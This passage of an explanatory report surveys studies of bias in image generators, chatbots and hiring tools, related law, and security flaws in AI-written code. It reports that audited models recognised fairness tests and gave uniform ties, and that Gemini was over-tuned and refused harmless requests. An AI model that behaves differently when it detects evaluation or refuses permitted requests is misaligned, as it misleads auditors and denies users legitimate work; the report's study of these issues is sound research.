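In image generators, the guidance setting described earlier has a similar effect, because it exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. If every picture in a group fits the prompt equally well, the group's share after guidance is proportional to

s₀ × (s₁ / s₀)^g

where s₀ is the group's share in pictures made without a prompt, s₁ is its share with the prompt but no extra guidance, and g is the guidance strength. Suppose that pictures made without a prompt are half men and half women, and that the prompt "a lawyer" gives 60 per cent men. With g at 2 the split becomes 69/31, exactly as it did at a temperature of 0.5. With g at 7.5, the usual setting for early versions of Stable Diffusion, it becomes about 95/5.

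Guidance can also create a skew when the prompt alone would produce none. If 60 per cent of the people in pictures made without a prompt are women, and adding a job title brings the split to 50/50, guidance amplifies that shift towards men as if the user had asked for it. With g at 4, the formula gives 77 per cent men, though real generators follow it only roughly.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in FLUX.2, an image generator released in 2025. The study compared weak and strong guidance for 25 jobs, each with four prompts. For jobs held mostly by men in the United States, stronger guidance raised the men's share in 96.2 per cent of cases. For jobs held mostly by women, it raised the women's share in only 39.6 per cent.

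The tipping point was about 63 per cent women. Below that, more guidance tended to push the pictures towards men. When the researchers shifted the estimate made without the job prompt towards men, the tipping point moved to 50 per cent and the difference between male and female amplification narrowed from 8.2 to 4.7 points. This mechanism therefore explains part of the imbalance in FLUX.2. It explained nearly all of it in Stable Diffusion 3, where the difference fell from 3.8 to 0.3 points.

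In a wider test of 33 jobs, the share of images showing women for each job varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across five guidance settings. A company's fairness result for one setting therefore gives little indication of what users will get at another. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also concludes that testers need to cover several settings.

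In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained small image generators on collections with a known skew, such as faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. They used the same simple labels in training and generation, so captions and prompts matched. The output was less skewed than the data with weak guidance and few denoising steps, but more skewed with strong guidance. A mismatch between captions and prompts therefore cannot be the only cause of amplification.

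The number of denoising steps affected the gender skew in Stable Diffusion too. When Roos and colleagues asked version 2.1 for a portrait of a lawyer, the share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent and rose with the number of steps. The skew kept growing well after picture quality had stopped improving.

### What human raters prefer

Developers often fine-tune a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. They train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs the way the raters would, then adjust the generator to produce output that scores well. In the ideal case, the odds of one kind of output over another become

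new odds = old odds × exp(Δ / β)

where Δ is the difference in score and β sets how closely the generator must stay to its original behaviour. Suppose raters choose a picture of a man over an equally good picture of a woman 55 times in 100. Under the usual scoring rule Δ is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a man by about 7.4, and a 60/40 split becomes about 92/8. Training rarely reaches this ideal, but a preference too slight for any one rater to notice can still produce a large skew.

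In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) followed this process through each stage for video. They found that two widely used datasets of human choices strongly favoured pictures of white people, and that reward models trained on those choices favoured them even more. They then fine-tuned the same video generator with different reward models and asked for clips of "a person" doing 42 activities, such as baking or riding a bike. Reward models that favoured one gender shifted the clips towards that gender.

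The researchers compared the same generator before and after fine-tuning, so the results are good evidence that fine-tuning causes bias. Fine-tuning improved how the videos looked, but it also made stereotypes steadier by keeping a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame. The researchers used AI models to judge gender and ethnicity. These models have their own biases, although the researchers combined three of them to reduce individual errors.

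### From the 2023 studies to current image generators

Two investigations in 2023 drew wide attention to bias in image generators. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 produced stereotyped pictures from ordinary prompts about jobs and traits, and that asking for the opposite of the stereotype often failed to remove it. Bloomberg generated thousands of pictures with Stable Diffusion and found that about 3 per cent of the judges were women, compared with 34 per cent of real American judges. Roos and colleagues note that Bianchi's group compared the pictures with real-world statistics, which cannot show whether the model exaggerated its training data or only copied it, and the same limit applies to Bloomberg's comparison.

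Gupta and Brown tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion improved. They generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs, using four versions of the model and five gender-neutral prompts, and classified each person's apparent gender with software.

| Version | Pictures showing men | Average gap in women's share against the US workforce, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 |
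| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 |

The newest version did best overall, but the one before it did worst. The share of women rose in some jobs and fell in others. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed far more female teachers and social workers than earlier versions, but 98 per cent of its pilots were men, up from 80 to 88 per cent. Men make up 91 per cent of American pilots, so the earlier versions had overrepresented women in that job.

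Stereotypes alone cannot explain the results, because 57.6 per cent of the pictures showed men even for ten jobs with a reputation as women's work. This suggests a general bias towards showing men as well. Gupta and Brown used the same guidance strength and small picture size for every version, although the two newer ones were designed for larger pictures. Different settings might have changed how the versions ranked.

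Commercial generators may behave differently. In a small comparison covering five of the most stereotyped jobs, Gupta and Brown found that 68.5 per cent of the pictures from OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed men, compared with 84.5 per cent of those from the Stable Diffusion models. The OpenAI figure comes from only 20 pictures per job.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) describes a larger test of two commercial image generators, run in January 2026 with prompts that named no job. Each generator produced 400 photorealistic pictures per prompt.

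| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

OpenAI's generator mostly showed men and Google's almost always showed women. Women made up 61.5 per cent of the pooled pictures, a fairly mild skew that neither generator has. A single prompt would not have been enough to measure the skew either, since replacing "a human being" with "someone" reversed the majority in the OpenAI pictures. Seshadri and colleagues had found the same effect of wording in Stable Diffusion, where "a portrait photo of an attorney" mostly gave men and "a photo of an attorney at work" mostly gave women.

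Software classified 96.9 per cent of the people in pictures from OpenAI's generator and 95.9 per cent of those from Google's as white. It found no Black or Asian people among Google's 1,600 pictures. Such software makes mistakes, especially on synthetic faces, but it would have to misclassify a very large share of the faces to hide a balanced mix. The companies have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of these skews comes from the data and how much from later adjustments.

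### Prompts in other languages

Most of these tests used English prompts and American statistics, and a translated prompt may not be equivalent to the original. In German, for example, the ordinary word for a doctor, "Arzt", is masculine. Balestri cites experiments in which people who read a masculine form tended to think of a man, even when told that it covered everyone. If an image generator produces images of men for "Arzt", a tester cannot easily separate the model's bias from the effect of the prompt's grammar. A longer neutral phrase avoids the masculine noun but may differ from the captions in the training data, the problem that Seshadri and colleagues identified.

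*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) examined five image generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3, for gender bias, ethnic bias and bias caused by the prompt's language. It found systematic bias, but the standard measures agreed only partly with the judgements of people who compared the pictures. Users may therefore still consider a generator's pictures biased after its developer has improved its score on a standard measure.

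### Age, gender and dialect in text

Text and pictures on the web can misrepresent the world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men across jobs and social roles, although US census data shows no systematic age difference between working men and women. In production and service industries, women were older than men in the census in every year examined, but appeared younger in Google's pictures.

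Language models have learned the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the more strongly the model associated a social role with men, the more strongly it associated that role with older age (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect).

To test a newer model, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs in June 2024, for 54 occupations and 32 names, with the male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. For the same occupation, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. When the researchers gave no name and let the model choose the applicant's gender, the women were still 1.3 years younger. These gaps are modest, but nothing in the prompts justified them, and a user who asks for one CV cannot see them.

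Models can also show bias based on how someone writes. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models associated the African American English version with much more negative adjectives, even though some of them described Black people positively when asked directly. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so the study is weak evidence about the models people use now.

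### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

The gap between direct and indirect questions extends beyond dialect. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 a standard multiple-choice test with questions about people that provide too little information to answer. A biased model might guess that the older of two people is forgetful, but GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

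The researchers then adapted a test from psychology. They gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a list of words and told them to pair each word with one of two groups. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Across more than 33,000 prompts, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models also made biased recommendations in related decision tasks, but the bias was weaker.

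A weakness of the word test is that it makes the model choose, and "black" has unpleasant meanings in English unrelated to race, as in "a black mood". Bai and colleagues found smaller effects when they used African names instead of the word "black", as one would expect if the colour's other meanings explain part of the result. That objection does not apply to the tests on gender and science, where all eight models linked science more with boys than with girls.

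Safety training may contribute to the problem. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that fine-tuning made models look unbiased on direct questions but increased their bias in word association tests. When a prompt was ambiguous about race, the fine-tuned models were less likely to represent race internally. The researchers suggest that this kept the models' safeguards from being triggered. A model could then refuse an openly racist request but still complete a word list in a racist way.

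None of this shows which test a company should use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three short artificial tests with three realistic writing tasks on seven models. One artificial test used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients" and measured whether the model linked "she" to the physician. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English.

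The model with the least bias on the artificial tests was no more likely than one picked at random to be the least biased on the writing tasks. Seven models are too few to rule out a weak relationship. But bias on one writing task was also a poor guide to bias on the other two, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still describe nearly every imaginary engineer as a man. Bai and colleagues' word lists may not reflect bias in ordinary use either, since few users ask a chatbot to sort adjectives by race. A company that wants to know whether its product is biased has to test it on the task it performs, with the settings it will use and prompts like those its customers write.

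### Does biased output change what people believe?

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran the clearest experiment on this question. They had 459 Americans search Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After choosing and uploading a picture, each participant estimated the average age of people in an occupation. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman gave ages 1.75 years lower than the group that had searched for unrelated things, and those who uploaded a picture of a man gave ages 0.64 years higher.

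Part of that difference may have existed before the search. People who had seen no pictures of an occupation already gave ages 2.15 years lower if they thought women usually did the job. With the occupation and the participant held constant, seeing pictures widened the gap by 0.84 years, which is a small change from a single picture, though people see many.

Participants picked their own pictures and were not randomly assigned to see a man or a woman. Someone who already imagined a job as young women's work could have picked a matching picture and then given a low age. The experiment also measured beliefs only immediately afterwards, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

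Generated pictures could have a weaker effect than search results if people know they are synthetic, or a stronger one if they are more skewed. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to see skewed or balanced generated pictures, tell only some of them where the pictures came from, and question them again weeks later.

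## What happens when biased output enters decisions?

A biased model can deprive someone of a job interview, a loan or a medical test. Researchers have studied hiring most closely. Their tests show that current models often treat identical applications from different groups almost equally, but some prompts produce gaps of several percentage points, and the gaps do not always favour the groups one would expect. Human review is a weak safeguard, because people tend to follow the model's recommendation.

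### Tests with matched applications

The matched applications described earlier, which differ only in the applicant's name, can test employers as well as software. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 such applications to large American companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

An early test of software by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, drew wide attention. It used three embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers. All three descended from Mistral-7B, a generative model. If a is the list for a job description and b the list for a CV, their similarity is

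a · b / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

In one study, researchers put names associated with Black or White men and women on 554 real CVs, compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions and treated the most similar ones as selected. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of the tests, and female names in 11.1 per cent. CVs with Black men's names did worst. CVs from the right occupation had similarity scores only 0.0437 higher on average than CVs from the wrong one, so a small change caused by a name could plausibly move someone across the cut-off.

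The 85.1 per cent figure is a share of tests, so it does not measure how many applicants would lose an interview. The result also depended on how common the names were. One set was chosen to mirror the US population, so its White names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large text collection as its Black male names. Matching the names' frequencies differently could change which race the models favoured in most tests. An applicant with a rare name loses out whatever the cause, but race alone cannot explain the result.

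### Audits that found the opposite

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took the application files of 801 people seeking teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked eight language models to rate the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, supplied only the CV or moved the job to a mostly White school district.

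Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model gave a yes or no to a phone interview for 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a Black or a White name. GPT-3.5 accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, which gives a gap of

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

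Every later model either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected an earlier pro-White bias and have since moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but their sample had only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5. That model favoured women and minorities in the Texas test, so a model's age cannot be the whole explanation.

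Pay estimates can still favour men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills the same in both. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions.

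Part of that gap came from wording, since the female versions used descriptions such as "people manager" and the male ones "technical lead", which a recruiter might reasonably value differently. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior role.

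### Why the direction changes

The most likely explanation is that pretraining teaches a model the stereotypes in its data, while fine-tuning counteracts them. The net bias is the difference between these two effects, which can be positive or negative and can change with the prompt.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model's bias in hiring decisions depends heavily on the prompt. The models had little bias in a simple test that included instructions not to discriminate. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, consistently favouring Black and female candidates.

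A stricter standard can increase a gap without changing the underlying preference. If a model accepts a share p of candidates and a name shifts the log-odds of acceptance by a small amount d, the acceptance rate changes by about

p(1 − p) × d

When d is 0.4, the gap is about 2 percentage points if the model accepts 95 per cent of candidates and 10 if it accepts half. A lenient test can therefore hide a preference that would appear when a selective employer uses the model. The formula explains the size of a gap but not its direction.

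### Lending and medicine

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran one of the few tests to use the same method across hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They gave five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications and patient files that differed only in the name. The models rated each file, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four files together. None of the 36 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The gap between Black and White candidates in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

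The researchers planted artificial gaps in the medical rankings to check that the method could detect bias. It reliably detected the larger gaps, but not those as small as the effects in dispute. The evidence against bias is therefore strongest for hiring, where they later expanded the ranking test to 750 groups of four candidates, and weaker for rankings of borrowers and patients. The test had only 12 basic files in each field and signalled race or gender only through names.

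Explicit descriptions of patients can have much larger effects. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different social descriptions. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBT patients about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as rich. Wealth doesn't make a scan more necessary, although some social facts are relevant to a doctor, since a homeless patient may have nowhere to recover.

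### What can a single test certify?

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Under a long-standing US guideline, a ratio of 80 per cent or less is a warning sign, but the city's law does not require employers to act on any result.

The ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. If a tool selects 62 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio is 81 per cent, just above the warning level. If it selects 22 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men, the gap is still 12 points but the ratio is 45 per cent. In Gaebler and colleagues' data, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants when only the top rating counted as a pass, but White applicants did better when a rating of 4 was enough. Those estimates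 were imprecise, and real applicants may differ in their qualifications, so the researchers also ran the matched test.

Matched tests can miss some biases because they measure only the effect of the details that the tester changes. Karvonen and Marks found that models also reacted to attendance at a historically Black college. A tool could therefore treat every name alike and still disadvantage a group through its members' colleges, neighbourhoods or career gaps. Results also depend on which CVs are compared. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored an underqualified CV lower with a name associated with any of the three races tested than with no name. A test that compared named CVs only with the nameless version would have found bias against all three groups.

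The test can also influence the answers. When the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study were asked to say in their own words what an obvious audit was for, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They always ranked four candidates equally when the applications differed only in name. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference, but this kind of side-by-side test cannot reveal one either. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, the largest demographic effect.

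A certificate should therefore specify the model version, the prompt, the type of output and the cut-off, and lapse when any of these changes. If an employer asks a model to rank applications, the test should examine its rankings of applications of varying quality. Even a good law achieves little without inspection. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

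### Does human review protect applicants?

Many employers respond to concerns about bias by having a person make the final choice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 Americans recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants who rejected the fifth therefore had to choose either two White candidates and one from the other group, or the reverse.

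Each participant first chose without AI advice and then with simulated recommendations of varying bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real embedding models, and also tested the same bias in the opposite direction. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose mostly White candidates, based on 1,526 usable trials.

| AI recommendations | Highly paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
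|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them so closely that the researchers could not detect a difference. Participants slightly resisted extreme bias. The recommendations influenced even people who called them poor. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand shifted some choices about 13 per cent away from stereotypes, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

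The design probably exaggerates the problem. The four candidates were equally good, so the employer lost nothing when participants followed the advice, which was a sensible way to break a tie. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so we cannot tell whether participants would have accepted an obvious mistake. Their careers were also not at stake. But professionals may not do much better. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI still tended to accept its inconsistent recommendations.

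Reviewers also miss bias because a small difference between groups shows up only in records of thousands of decisions. Suppose a tool accepts 53 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another. An analyst would need about 4,350 equally qualified applicants from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. A recruiter who reads one file at a time can catch an error visible in that file, such as an invented qualification, but could not notice this gap.

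Asking reviewers to record their own choice before they see the recommendation might help, since participants showed no significant preference for either group when they chose alone. But it would remove much of the time the recommendation saves.

Hiring without software would not necessarily be fairer. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study in which automated CV screening narrowed the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters. An employer choosing between a tool and its existing process should test both.

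### Attempts at correction

Balancing the training data is the most direct remedy. A developer can add pictures of female engineers, or copy each sentence about a male engineer and change the gender. This works for the traits and jobs that the developer thinks of, but other details in the data still indicate the same traits. Amazon had this problem with an experimental recruiting tool, which was trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and penalised the word "women's". Its engineers made the tool ignore such terms, but they could not rule out that it would disadvantage women in other ways, and the company abandoned it.

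Instructions are easier to use but less reliable. Telling GPT-3.5 to follow US anti-discrimination rules did not change the overall pattern in the Texas test. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, including a long warning about the law, but gaps still appeared once the prompt contained realistic detail. Asking a model to explain its decision did not expose the bias, because the explanations for biased choices sounded neutral.

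Fine-tuning can hide a bias or reverse it, and in either case an applicant can still be rejected unfairly. As described earlier, fine-tuning made some models look fair on direct questions while their word associations became more biased. If Gao and colleagues are right about later models, it also replaced an advantage for White men with a smaller or larger advantage for other people.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the numbers a model computes as it reads, known as activations. They averaged the activations for texts about, say, men and women, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, that separates the two groups. They then replaced each activation v with

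v − (v · u − b) × u

where b is the midpoint between the groups. After the edit, every candidate has the same value in that direction, as if the model had placed everyone halfway between male and female. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even when the only clue to race was a college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two model families and by 1 to 3.7 per cent in another.

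The edit requires access to the model's internal calculations, so the provider of a commercial chatbot could apply it but an employer that buys the chatbot cannot. It also needs a separate direction for each trait, and the researchers tested only race and gender. But it is the most promising of these remedies, because it still worked when the prompt changed.

Google's Gemini is the best-known case of over-correction. In February 2024, users found that its image generator showed people of several races when asked for German soldiers of 1943 or America's founding fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where this was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google began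 restoring the feature that August, with a new image model.

The correction diversified images of "a doctor", where diversity was a reasonable default, but also images of Third Reich soldiers, where it was a factual error. Later adjustments did not produce balance either. In the January 2026 test described earlier, a Google generator asked for "a person" showed a woman 99 per cent of the time.

### The world as it is or as it ought to be?

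Some people think a model should reflect the world as it is, so if 16 per cent of American engineers are women, about 16 per cent of the engineers it generates should be too. This gives developers a standard they can check and stops a few companies from deciding what society ought to look like. Users who want something different can ask for it.

Critics reply that today's figures partly reflect past discrimination, and that pictures can help preserve it by shaping what people expect. The standard is also less neutral than it looks, because a developer has to choose a country, a year and a definition of the job. Nor can a single picture of one engineer show that 16 per cent of engineers are women. But an equal split is no more neutral, and it misleads anyone who wants to know what a profession looks like.

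Who appears in a generated image should depend on how the image will be used. A historical illustration should be accurate, while a school may reasonably want a careers leaflet that shows pupils what they could become. When a prompt leaves this open, a developer could vary the people shown and publish the rule it follows.

The case for having a model reproduce existing patterns is much weaker when people use its output to make decisions about individuals. A model that estimates a lower salary for a woman may be predicting accurately what a discriminatory market would pay her, but an employer who uses that estimate to set her pay is also discriminating against her. Equality law in the United States and Europe generally forbids employers to judge someone by the average for their sex or race, even when the average is correct.

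### Law on automated decisions

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification. Disparate impact claims suit cases involving software because they don't require proof of intent. In April 2025, however, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

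The most important lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, brought in 2023 against a company whose software screens applicants for other employers. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, as well as a claim that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

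More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case against Workday. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that no evidence shows its AI features ever scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data contained no ages. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The case shows how hard it is for rejected applicants to prove bias when they cannot see whether a tool scored them.

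The EU AI Act tries to prevent that by regulating systems before they cause harm. It classifies AI for recruitment, personal credit scoring and emergency triage as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for bias, keep records and design for human oversight, and they may process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. The law also requires that human overseers be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. But some of the participants who distrusted the recommendations were swayed anyway, which suggests that awareness is not enough.

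These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which also delayed some marking duties, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools. Until then, applicants in the EU have to rely on existing equality and data protection law.

Colorado has retreated further. Its 2024 law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, explanations of refusals and a chance to ask for human review. Review after a complaint may work better than routine approval, because the reviewer has the applicant's objections to consider. Connecticut, by contrast, has barred employers since October from using AI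 as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

US federal purchasing policy aims to prevent over-correction for bias. The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites AI-generated images that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Guidance issued in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order does not cover private sales, but a company that sells the same model to everyone may change it for all customers to comply.

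A vendor can satisfy both this policy and discrimination law by making its model treat identical applications the same way. The conflict begins when a disparity remains between groups of real applicants and the vendor changes the model to reduce it, which one side would call a remedy and the other a distortion.

### Why a stereotyped picture escapes discrimination law

Discrimination law is easier to apply to a biased decision than to biased images. It mostly covers particular dealings, such as employment, housing, credit and services, and a claimant usually has to show that they were treated worse than someone else was or would have been. A woman rejected by a hiring tool can name the job, the employer and the man who got the interview. A court could not easily identify what someone loses by seeing a hundred generated pictures of male chief executives, because the pictures are not a dealing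 with that person and their effect on any one viewer is probably too small to prove.

The law does cover some public messages. In the *Feryn* case in 2008, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer discriminated by announcing that it would not recruit immigrants, even though no rejected applicant had complained. A recruitment advert showing only young white men is much less explicit, but it could still be evidence in a case about who was hired. Advertising rules can go further. Britain's have banned harmful gender stereotypes since 2019, and people can complain without being victims themselves.

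Stereotyped text can also enter a decision without anyone noticing. When Keita and colleagues asked models to justify their recommendations, the justifications for the female versions of the CVs used more words about warmth and fewer about drive and competence, largely because the models repeated descriptions already in the CVs. If a manager rejects an applicant after reading only the model's justification, the applicant has a decision to challenge but would need to see the justification to know what influenced it.

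## What is different about models that write code?

A flaw in generated code can do harm when a computer runs the code, even if nobody reads it. A deepfake has to deceive a viewer and a biased recommendation has to influence a decision, but any intruder who finds a security hole in a program can exploit it. Current coding models usually write programs that work, but in a demanding test from October 2026, the best model's code was both working and secure only a quarter of the time. Models also recommend software that does not exist, reproduce keys and licensed code from their training data, and copy flaws from the surrounding code.

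### Code that works but is not secure

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend. It often has no effect in normal use, so a user who tries the program may see nothing wrong. For example, a program that unpacks uploaded archives may handle ordinary archives correctly but let a specially made one write files outside the intended folder.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on 89 programming scenarios. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers chose scenarios where serious mistakes are common, so the figure is not an estimate for all of Copilot's code.

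Newer models do better. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran 32 models from seven families on 119 short tasks, 100 times each, and tested every program for both function and security. They measured

gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gap had narrowed by 17.5 points since GPT-4o. Google's models had also become more secure, but their share of working programs had risen about as fast, from 69 to 94 per cent, so their gap had hardly changed.

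Upgrading a model can also introduce a weakness that the previous version avoided. On one task, the older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that used a simple text search. The newest ones used a more complex pattern search, which an attacker can exploit to overload the computer.

Writing secure code is harder in larger projects. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code, which ranged from a single function to thousands of lines, and had six coding agents rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. Depending on the model, between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of the solutions worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of solutions that both worked and were secure, at 25.1 per cent. The researchers then repeated the test on four other models, adding one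 sentence that asked for secure code.

| Model | Works, no reminder | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder helped three of the four models considerably, but most of their code still failed. Without it, agents did best on memory errors (34.3 per cent secure), where the defence is usually a check next to the code being written. They almost never succeeded (0.7 per cent) when the program had to withhold information, because the description did not say what was confidential, and a human programmer would also have had to guess or ask.

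These scores show that the fact that code works is weak evidence that it is secure. They do not measure what share of everyday generated code is secure, because Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, all taken from places where a real project had already gone wrong. That selection also means the scores do not show that models are worse than people. Such a comparison would require giving people the same descriptions.

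Developers also have little incentive to close the gap. They reward models for passing tests that need not include attacks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, notes that standard correctness benchmarks do not measure quality. A customer who chooses a model by its ranking on those benchmarks learns nothing about its security.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of software that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model can produce a plausible name for a package that does not exist. If an attacker registers that name, anyone who follows the model's advice will install whatever the attacker has put there. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It is a supply-chain attack, meaning it reaches victims through a component they chose to install.

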